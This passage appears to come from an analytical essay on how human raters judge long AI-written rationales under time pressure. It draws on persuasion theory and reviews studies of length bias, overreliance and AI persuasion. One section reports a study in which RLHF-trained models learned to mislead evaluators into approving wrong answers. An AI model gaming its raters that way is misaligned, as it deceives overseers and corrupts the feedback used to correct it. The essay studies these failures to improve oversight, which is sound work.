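The 1983 experiment had about 114 participants. In an experiment of that size, an interaction is significant only if the estimated f² is about .036 or higher. If the true value is near .025, every significant result overestimates the effect. Most attempts would produce nonsignificant results, and if researchers didn't publish those, the effect would look both large and reliable in the published record. Little selective publication would be needed to create that impression, though this doesn't prove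 that any occurred here or in the involvement studies.

Chance doesn't so easily explain why the two large replications disagree. Even if the effect were as small as the lower end of the nine-site interval, an experiment with 2,365 people would detect it about 96 percent of the time, yet Many Labs 3 found an effect of almost exactly zero. Most likely, something about the Many Labs 3 procedure weakened the effect, as Petty and Cacioppo said.

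The direct comparison of the two procedures neither confirms nor refutes this. Suppose the revised procedure produces an f² of .025 and the nine sites divided their participants evenly between the procedures. If the Many Labs 3 procedure removed the effect entirely, researchers would need about 1,250 people to detect the difference, which is roughly how many took part. If it only halved the effect, they would need about 5,000. The nonsignificant result is therefore some evidence against the Many Labs 3 procedure having eliminated the effect, but almost none against it having weakened the effect.

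Neither replication tested personal relevance, which provides a different kind of evidence from enjoyment of thinking because experimenters can randomly assign who expects an exam next year but not who enjoys thinking. The 1981 exam experiment and the razor experiment imply an f² of about .04 and .12, respectively, for the interaction of relevance and argument quality, though small published experiments are likely to overestimate this effect too. If f² is .04, an experiment would need about 180 people to detect the interaction, more than the 145 in the exam experiment.

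## What the theories predict for a rushed rater reading a long AI rationale

Each student in the exam experiment heard one recording and gave one opinion. A paid rater of AI answers may judge dozens of texts a day, against a timer that can affect their pay. The theories predict how such conditions affect scrutiny, but the conditions vary greatly between projects.

### The conditions raters work under

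Some raters have time to think. *Cheems* (2025) describes 29 full-time raters of Chinese-language answers who each compared about 40 sets of three answers in an eight-hour day, or 12 minutes per set, and could look up facts. Online workers in *PlaylistEval* (2026), who earned $8.23 an hour on average, took a median of 7 to 11 minutes to choose between two answers about videos. In *MRMR* (2025), raters spent about ten minutes on each question in their own academic field. They saw a proposed answer with an AI-written explanation and had to decide from their own knowledge whether the answer was right. The instructions warned them that the explanation might be wrong.

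Others describe much tighter limits. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a newspaper report about people who rate Google's Gemini models. One rater said her time for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response. Most adults can read 500 words in two or three minutes, so the shorter limit mainly reduced her time for checking. A former worker on another platform had five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback.

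That second account comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. Of the 69 percent who had to meet an average time per task, more than half said that time was often too short to do the task accurately. The two groups recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints, and not all respondents rated AI answers. But the German foundation FES also describes average handling time as one of the most widely used metrics in data work.

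Hourly pay ranges from the survey's median of $15 to an average of $105 at the recruitment company Mercor, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. Whether raters are paid when a task runs over may matter more for how closely they read. A rater in the survey said he earned nothing for the extra minutes. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert recalls that a client cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that exceeded it. Some projects pay only after a supervisor approves the result, according to 世界新聞網's *熱門新兼職「給AI打分數」看似輕鬆簡單 教授卻嘆：錢不好賺*, a Chinese-language news report.

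Projects also differ in how much their raters know. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons, for which the chip company NVIDIA used over 6,400 raters. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* (2026), some of whom earned $100 to $150 an hour, could skip any task outside their practice area. In late 2024, by contrast, Google told contract raters not to skip specialized prompts but to rate the parts they understood and note their lack of expertise, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms.

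Wang and colleagues told raters to put overall helpfulness and correctness first, and normally not to let length directly affect their preference. If two answers seemed tied, raters were to slightly prefer the shorter one. Even so, 31 percent of the raters' short justifications contained a word about length or detail. Some of these words, such as "comprehensive," may refer to what an answer covered, so the figure doesn't show that raters broke the rule.

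### From working conditions to variables

Most of these conditions correspond to something persuasion researchers have varied. The table gives only the direction of each effect, because neither theory predicts its size.

| Condition | Variable in the theories | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| A few minutes per task | Ability, through time pressure | Less scrutiny, so length counts for relatively more |
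| A subject the rater doesn't know | Ability, through knowledge | Flaws go unnoticed, and length stands in for quality |
| No pay for running over | Motivation | The rater settles for less confidence and stops sooner |
| Several raters for each item | Shared responsibility | Less effort, unless someone can identify each rater's work |
| Having to explain a choice | Accountability for process | More scrutiny, if the rater expects it and doesn't know which answer the reviewer prefers |
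| Having to match other raters | Accountability to a known or guessable audience | The rater chooses what others are likely to choose |
| An instruction to ignore length | Whether a heuristic seems applicable | Length counts for less, but scrutiny need not increase |
| A warning that the explanation may be wrong | Confidence and forewarning | More scrutiny if there is time, but perhaps also unfair resistance to a sound explanation |

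Some features of Wang and colleagues' rating project should encourage careful reading, and others should discourage it. The raters had relevant expertise and could use a search engine, but three to five people judged each pair of answers, which may have made each rater feel less responsible for the result. Having to write a short reason for each preference should also encourage care. But the first sentence of the reason had to state which response was better, which may have led raters to justify a choice they had already made.

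### Five predictions

1. A rater who is rushed, or who knows little about the subject, will favor the longer rationale more than an unhurried expert does. Both theories predict this for readers who lack the time or knowledge to evaluate the content. If experts with plenty of time favored longer rationales just as strongly, the prediction would fail, however strong the preference was. The unimodel adds an exception, because a flaw that takes only a second to see, such as a distance given in kilograms, should put off hurried raters too.

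2. Extra time will improve the judgments only of raters who know the subject. An engineer can use ten more minutes to test each step of a calculation. A novice can reread the steps but still has no way to tell a valid one from an invalid one. Access to a search engine weakens this prediction, because it lets a novice use the time to acquire some of the missing knowledge. The difference between novices and experts should therefore be largest for errors in reasoning, which are harder to look up than a date or a name.

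3. Making raters answer for how they reached a judgment will help more than making them answer for agreeing with others. A rater who has to match her colleagues does well to guess what they will choose, and if they favor length, so should she. In the *Cheems* project, two raters worked separately and had to reach 90 percent agreement. They settled disputes using written guidelines rather than personal judgment, so the result depended on how well the guidelines covered the case. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings of each pair that agreed most. If four of five raters liked a long rationale and the fifth found its flaw, this procedure could discard the only correct rating. What remained would look highly consistent.

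4. If no rater can see a flaw, neither effort nor additional raters will catch it. Suppose three raters judge independently and the majority decides. If each has a 70 percent chance of choosing the better answer, the majority has a 78 percent chance. If a hidden flaw reduces each rater's chance to 40 percent, the majority's falls to 35 percent, so adding raters makes the result worse. Attention checks don't solve this problem either. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) mixed in comparisons with a known answer, choosing ones for which a model trained to predict human preferences was more than 99.99 percent sure. Checks that clear can expose a careless rater, but they can't show whether a careful one would notice a subtle mistake.

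5. Fluent prose will make raters who read closely surer of whatever they already think about a rationale, so it should help a flawed one only if they have missed the flaw. Among raters who skim, it should help good and bad rationales alike.

### A toy model

A small formula shows how scrutiny, knowledge and length might combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers and isn't part of either theory:

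Appeal = e × Q + (1 − e) × C

Here e is scrutiny, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), Q is the quality the rater sees in the content, and C is the persuasive effect of length. The rater chooses the rationale with more appeal.

Suppose a short, sound rationale has Q = 2 and C = 0, and a long, flawed one has Q = −1 and C = 3. The short one's appeal is 2e, and the long one's is −e + 3(1 − e) = 3 − 4e. The short one is more appealing only if 2e > 3 − 4e, which requires e > .5.

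If the rater can't see the flaw, the long rationale may even look better than the short one, because it seems to offer more good reasons. We can represent this by changing the long rationale's Q from −1 to 2.5.

| Scrutiny (e) | Short, sound | Long, flaw visible | Long, flaw invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| .2 | .4 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| .5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.75 |
| .8 | 1.6 | −.2 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 2.5 |

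The long rationale is now more persuasive at every level of scrutiny. More time can raise e, but only knowledge, or a tool that supplies it, can lower the Q the rater sees in a flawed argument. If the rater half notices the flaw and so gives the long rationale a Q of 1, e must reach .75 before the short one is more persuasive.

Telling raters to ignore length would reduce C. If it halved the effect of length to 1.5, the sound rationale would score higher than the visibly flawed one at any e above a third, so even fairly hurried raters would often choose correctly. If raters can't see the flaw, removing the effect of length entirely wouldn't help, because the flawed rationale would score 2.5e and the sound one 2e.

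The formula assumes that the cue loses influence exactly as fast as the content gains it, which is a crude version of the elaboration likelihood model's claim about relative importance. In the heuristic-systematic model, a cue can keep a separate influence on careful readers. But if length kept its full pull of 3 at every level of scrutiny, the sound rationale would never win, even against one with a visible flaw. Chaiken and her colleagues found that clear arguments can outweigh a cue that contradicts them, so they wouldn't expect that result. The formula also leaves out the possibility that a long, impressive text makes its vague passages look better, which would raise Q as well as C.

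### Where the analogy strains

The experiments mostly measured whether people favored a policy or a product, whereas a rater has to judge whether an answer is correct. This could make raters worse judges than the experiments suggest. Unlike the exam arguments, a rationale for the answer to a physics problem can't promise benefits such as a higher starting salary, so its quality depends almost entirely on how well it supports its conclusion. Students tended to overlook that support in the exam arguments. But raters know that their job is to evaluate, and happy students responded more to the quality of the fee arguments when researchers asked them to evaluate it.

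Raters also usually compare texts, while nearly all of the experiments gave each person one message. Two rationales that disagree at a particular step show the rater where to look, and *PlaylistEval* underlined the differences between the answers. In Chaiken's terms, the disagreement should also lower her confidence and so encourage her to read on. But a comparison also makes a difference in length obvious. A rater may not think of a 400-word rationale as long until she sees a 150-word one beside it.

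Raters are also paid, and they repeat the task many times. A student in a laboratory has no chance to learn which cues mislead, but a rater who gets prompt feedback might learn to distrust length, much as people in one experiment learned to distrust ease of reading. Feedback that good seems uncommon. In the survey of data workers, only 14 percent said the metrics for staying in good standing were completely clear. Higher pay may not make up for poor feedback, since even the largest payments hardly improved the Nairobi students' answers.

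According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), chatbots trained on human ratings had become good at sounding clever but weren't reliable enough, so AI companies now pay professionals to write detailed criteria for a good answer. Albarracin and Wyer's distracted readers could judge individual claims but had trouble combining them, and raters who score against a list with fixed weights don't have to combine their judgments themselves. The list should therefore make hurried raters less dependent on length, but only for qualities that its author thought to include. If nobody anticipated a particular error, the rater may award full marks to a rationale that contains it.

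Finally, a rushed rater who prefers the longer rationale may be choosing the better one. A difficult answer may need more steps to explain well, and Wang and colleagues told raters to mark down answers that were too short to include important information. A test of the first prediction therefore needs rationales that differ in length but not in quality, like the long and short interviews about the environment that Wood and colleagues wrote.

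## Studies of people judging AI answers

Most studies of human judges measure either which of two AI answers people prefer or whether they accept an answer the researchers know to be wrong. These studies are much more relevant to some of the five predictions than to others.

| Prediction | Evidence from human judges | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hurried or uninformed raters favor long rationales more than unhurried experts do | Partly supported: even experts favor length | A comparison of hurried with unhurried raters, or of novices with experts |
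| 2. Extra time helps only raters who know the subject | Untested | Different time limits for raters with more and less knowledge |
| 3. Answering for one's method helps more than answering for agreement | Untested | Random assignment to each kind of accountability |
| 4. Effort and extra raters don't catch a flaw that no rater can see | Partly supported: people often accept wrong answers | More effort, or more raters, applied to the same hidden flaws |
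| 5. Fluent prose makes careful raters surer of their own thoughts | Untested | The same argument in smooth and clumsy prose |

No result clearly contradicts any of the five, partly because few researchers have tested them directly.

### When the better answer is the shorter one

Longer answers are often better, which makes length bias hard to measure. In *JudgmentBench*, 51 lawyers compared answers to 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause. The researchers had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, write answers at three levels of quality, labeled excellent, good and intermediate. In 1,530 comparisons, the lawyers chose the higher-level answer 66.9 percent of the time. But the higher-level answer was also longer in 99.3 percent of the comparisons, so the lawyers may have just preferred longer answers.

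The researchers therefore reversed the lengths by keeping each excellent answer and having the model write a longer version of the weaker one. For example, if the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 3,000. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 pairs they had already judged at the original lengths.

| Excellent answer compared with | Pairs | Chose excellent answer when it was longer | Chose excellent answer when it was shorter |
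|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate answer | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good answer | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Either | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

A simple model assumes that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. The effect of length is then half of the 26.7-point drop, or about 13.3 points. The other differences between the answers raise the excellent answer's share by 7.0 points above an even split, so the lawyers would have chosen it 57 percent of the time if the answers had been equally long. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 5.7 to 20.5 points for length and 0.7 to 13.2 points for the other differences.

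The drop doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, because a longer memo can cover more of the client's problem and the new version may have improved as it grew. However, in the original comparisons the lawyers were not detectably more likely to choose the better answer when it was longer by a wide margin (p = .206). If they had valued the extra content, we would expect a bigger difference in length to matter more. The researchers suggest that the lawyers may have responded to which answer was longer rather than how much longer it was.

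The lawyers also worked fast. The instructions encouraged them to spend no more than 20 minutes on each comparison, but the median comparison took 1.92 minutes. The median difference in length between the two answers was about 600 words, which would take most adults more than two minutes to read. Each lawyer compared the same three answers in pairs, so some reading carried over. Even so, many can't have read everything closely.

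The raters were experts who chose to hurry, and the study had no novices or slower raters to compare them with. It therefore supports the idea that length sways raters, but not the more specific prediction that length sways hurried or uninformed raters more than others.

The same study also had lawyers score each answer against a detailed list of criteria. They gave the better answer the higher score in only 54.2 percent of pairs, counting ties as half, and took a median of 4.73 minutes per answer. The two answers earned the same score on about three quarters of the individual criteria. Scoring by a list may have made the lawyers rely less on length, as the work on distracted readers suggests, but it also made them worse at detecting the intended differences in quality. The researchers didn't repeat the length reversal with the lists, so we can't tell how much of the lists' poor result comes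 from ignoring length.

Length also affects how much people trust an answer they see on its own. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers from GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 with explanations that varied in length and in how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. People also had more confidence in explanations that began with a phrase like "I am somewhat sure" than in those that said "I am not sure." Trusting a confident phrase makes sense if the model's confidence matches its accuracy, but the longer explanations shouldn't have increased trust, since they didn't help people judge the answers.

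### Human and AI judges differ

Developers increasingly use AI models as judges, and some of the most precise measurements of length bias are of these models. Those results don't necessarily apply to people. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, GPT-4o disagreed with human judges in 419 cases in one test set. In 248 of them (59 percent), it chose a longer answer where people had preferred a concise one. An AI judge can therefore favor length more than people do.

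AI judges also don't all treat length alike. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from quality by adding mostly filler to some answers and cutting others short. All five AI judges could recognize the more complete answer when length and quality went together, and one, a Claude model, tended to mark down the padded answers. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of AI judges of medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in its ranking on one set of questions. The comparison controlled for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position, but the longer answers may still have contained better medical advice.

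### Accepting wrong answers

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on whether people notice when an AI assistant gives bad advice. People first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. With some people it always argued for the right answer, and with others always for the wrong one. In some experiments, a third group had an assistant that was right half the time.

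In the first experiment, 123 students learned after each conversation whether their new answer was correct. With this feedback, people accepted a reliable assistant's advice 67 percent of the time and a consistently wrong assistant's advice 21 percent of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, and Jones and colleagues concluded that the assistant's record made no difference in that case.

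This supports the idea that raters can learn to distrust misleading cues if they get prompt feedback. But developers can give such feedback only when they already know the right answers, and then they have less need for raters.

The assistants' arguments did influence people, since a conversation was much more persuasive than a bare hint such as "The correct answer is: A." But arguments for true answers were more persuasive than arguments for false ones only among people who had been very confident in their first answer. These people may have known more and so been better able to check the arguments. Confidence is a poor measure of knowledge, though, and the experiments didn't vary what people knew.

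People who scored high on need for cognition resisted the assistants most. They may have judged the arguments carefully or simply rejected all of them. To tell which, we would need to see their responses to true and false advice separately.

Adding raters may not help if most people get a question wrong. When 90 students answered the questions without advice, they were right 47 percent of the time on average, but on one question with two options, only 19 percent chose the right answer. If three such students answered that question independently and the majority decided, the chance of a right answer would fall to about 9 percent. This is only a calculation from the students' answers, but it shows that questions of the kind the fourth prediction describes exist.

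In an earlier study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators only about three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. They compared answers from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. After the training, the rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on a question-answering task and by 18.3 points on a programming task. The model had not become better at either task.

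The evaluators therefore missed more errors after training than before. They all had a time limit, so the experiment can't show how many they would have caught with an hour. It supports the part of the fourth prediction that says raters will miss errors they can't see, but doesn't test whether effort would reveal them. It also doesn't test the second prediction, which would require giving some evaluators more time and comparing those who knew the subject with those who didn't.

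### Making people think first

Buçinca and colleagues' *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested designs that make it harder for people to accept an AI's advice right away. These designs, called cognitive forcing functions, interrupt quick judgments and prompt people to think. One delayed the AI's suggestion. Compared with simply showing people an explanation of the AI's recommendation, the designs significantly reduced overreliance, meaning that people accepted wrong recommendations less often.

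The designs helped people with a high need for cognition most. If the designs had created a demand strong enough to make people low in need for cognition think as hard as everyone else, those people should have gained most, since they had more room to improve. A forced pause may give people time to think without motivating them to do so.

Users gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, according to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024). Researchers have since applied the same idea to writing with AI help. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can tire people, lower their performance and reduce their trust. A rater who is not paid for extra minutes would have even more reason to rush through a forced pause.

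To show that people are judging AI answers better, researchers must check both that overreliance falls and that people still accept good advice. A design that made people suspicious would also reduce overreliance, just as a warning of persuasive intent made students resist strong arguments.

### Many claims, true or false

Research on political persuasion offers the best evidence on whether people respond to how much an AI model says or to how accurate it is. It applies only indirectly to raters, because the participants were changing their opinions rather than checking answers. In 2025 Hackenburg and others tested 19 AI models in conversations about politics, telling them to use one of eight strategies. The instruction to give information was the most persuasive, moving opinions 2.26 points further than a plain instruction to persuade. Conversations with more fact-checkable claims changed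 people's minds more.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI model or a person. The AI models moved opinion 8.2 points further than randomly chosen online workers did, and 4.6 points further than 56 elite competitive debaters, who included four world champions and were paid to prepare. In the fourth, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more.

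The AI models wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, the researchers limited some AI replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed. That reduced the AI's claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and removed its advantage over debaters who had practiced against it (a difference of 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

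This limit gave people fewer claims and less text, but also a minute and a half between messages to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that long, rapid messages may have given people less opportunity to argue back. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the amount of information from the effect of time to think.

The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did when the researchers considered both, so people were probably not responding to length alone. They could still have used the number of claims as a cue, like the uninvolved students who found nine weak arguments more persuasive than three. Each claim could also add real support, or a longer list could be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish these explanations.

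Whether the claims were true seemed to matter little. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75 percent. With only 13 groups, the gap between those figures is weak evidence, but the participants' own reports are stronger evidence. The proportion of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as closely associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. This fits the fourth prediction, since most people can't check a statistic about immigration in the middle of a conversation.

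The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more, which slightly supports the first prediction. The difference was statistically reliable but small, and it compares AI with human persuaders, not long messages with short ones.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated their attitudes again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Under the elaboration likelihood model, if the AI had gained its advantage mainly by overwhelming people with text, its effect should have faded faster than the humans' effect. It didn't, which makes the result harder to explain by surface cues, but both remaining effects are too small to compare the rates precisely. Nobody measured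 how carefully the participants had been thinking, so this is only a loose test of the model.

Prompting a model to use information also doesn't always make it more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested the 2025 study's information prompt on seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The prompt made Claude and Grok models more persuasive but GPT models considerably less persuasive. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 raised support for its position by 17.1 percentage points with a plain prompt and by 12.7 with the information prompt. Telling a model to use information doesn't measure how many claims it makes, so this result doesn't refute the link between claims and persuasion. It does suggest that the prompt's effect depends on how a model follows it.

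### Seeming to argue well

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive debaters seemed with how well their arguments held up under formal debate rules. Nine AI systems and 13 computer science students debated government policy on healthcare, immigration and welfare. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. Crowdworkers then read pairs of short excerpts from the 192 debates and chose the more persuasive speaker, making 9,702 judgments.

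The nine AI systems took the top nine places in the crowdworkers' ranking. They did substantially worse in the ranking by debates won, where the students were competitive. The AI's writing evidently impressed readers more than was justified by its ability to defend a position. But the crowdworkers saw only four turns of a debate, while the formal result depended on all of it. A debater can also hold to a false claim without ever withdrawing it. The crowdworkers agreed only a little (.188 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though Robinson and colleagues found that the overall ranking was stable.

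*Label Over Logic?* (2026) varied both argument quality and a cue. It showed 505 American participants news comments, some of which contained a logical fallacy. The same comments appeared either with no label or with one that credited a human, an AI model or one of two human-AI combinations. The label influenced people's judgments of the fallacies more than it influenced AI models' judgments. A label doesn't change a comment's reasoning, so it shouldn't have affected readers who were judging the reasoning alone.

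Participants spent a median of 26 minutes on the study, so a strict deadline can't explain this influence. But the researchers didn't vary how much the issue mattered to people or how much time they had, so the study can't show whether people who think harder rely less on the label. No experiment described here combines strong and weak AI-written arguments with different levels of involvement, time or need for cognition, as the classic persuasion experiments did with human-written ones.

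### The untested predictions

The prediction about accountability remains untested, because none of these researchers varied what people had to answer for. Agreement among raters can't settle it. In the original comparisons in *JudgmentBench*, a lawyer's choice of quality level matched the majority of the other lawyers' choices 66.2 percent of the time. But the better answer was almost always longer, so the lawyers could have agreed because they all recognized quality or all preferred length. Researchers could test the prediction by telling half the raters that a reviewer will ask how they reached each judgment and the other half that a reviewer will check whether they matched their colleagues, then counting how many flawed rationales each group approved.

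Fluent prose raises a similar problem. Longer explanations could have made Steyvers and colleagues' participants more confident by acting as a simple cue or by making them surer of their favorable thoughts. To find out which, researchers would have to vary how smoothly an explanation reads without changing its argument, then ask people what they thought of the argument and how sure they were of those thoughts. Confident-sounding language, at least, doesn't explain the AI's success against the debaters, because the AI used fewer emphatic words than they did.

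Testing the first prediction would take a larger experiment than the length reversal in *JudgmentBench*, which used 300 judgments from 12 lawyers. That was enough to detect a 27-point effect of length but far too few to show whether the effect depends on time. In the larger experiment, each rater would choose between a sound rationale and a flawed one, with the flawed one longer in half the pairs. Half the raters would have three minutes and the rest as long as they wanted. If being shorter reduced the sound rationale's share of choices by 25 percentage points among hurried raters and by 10 points among unhurried ones, researchers would need about 1,400 independent judgments for an 80 percent chance of detecting the 15-point difference.
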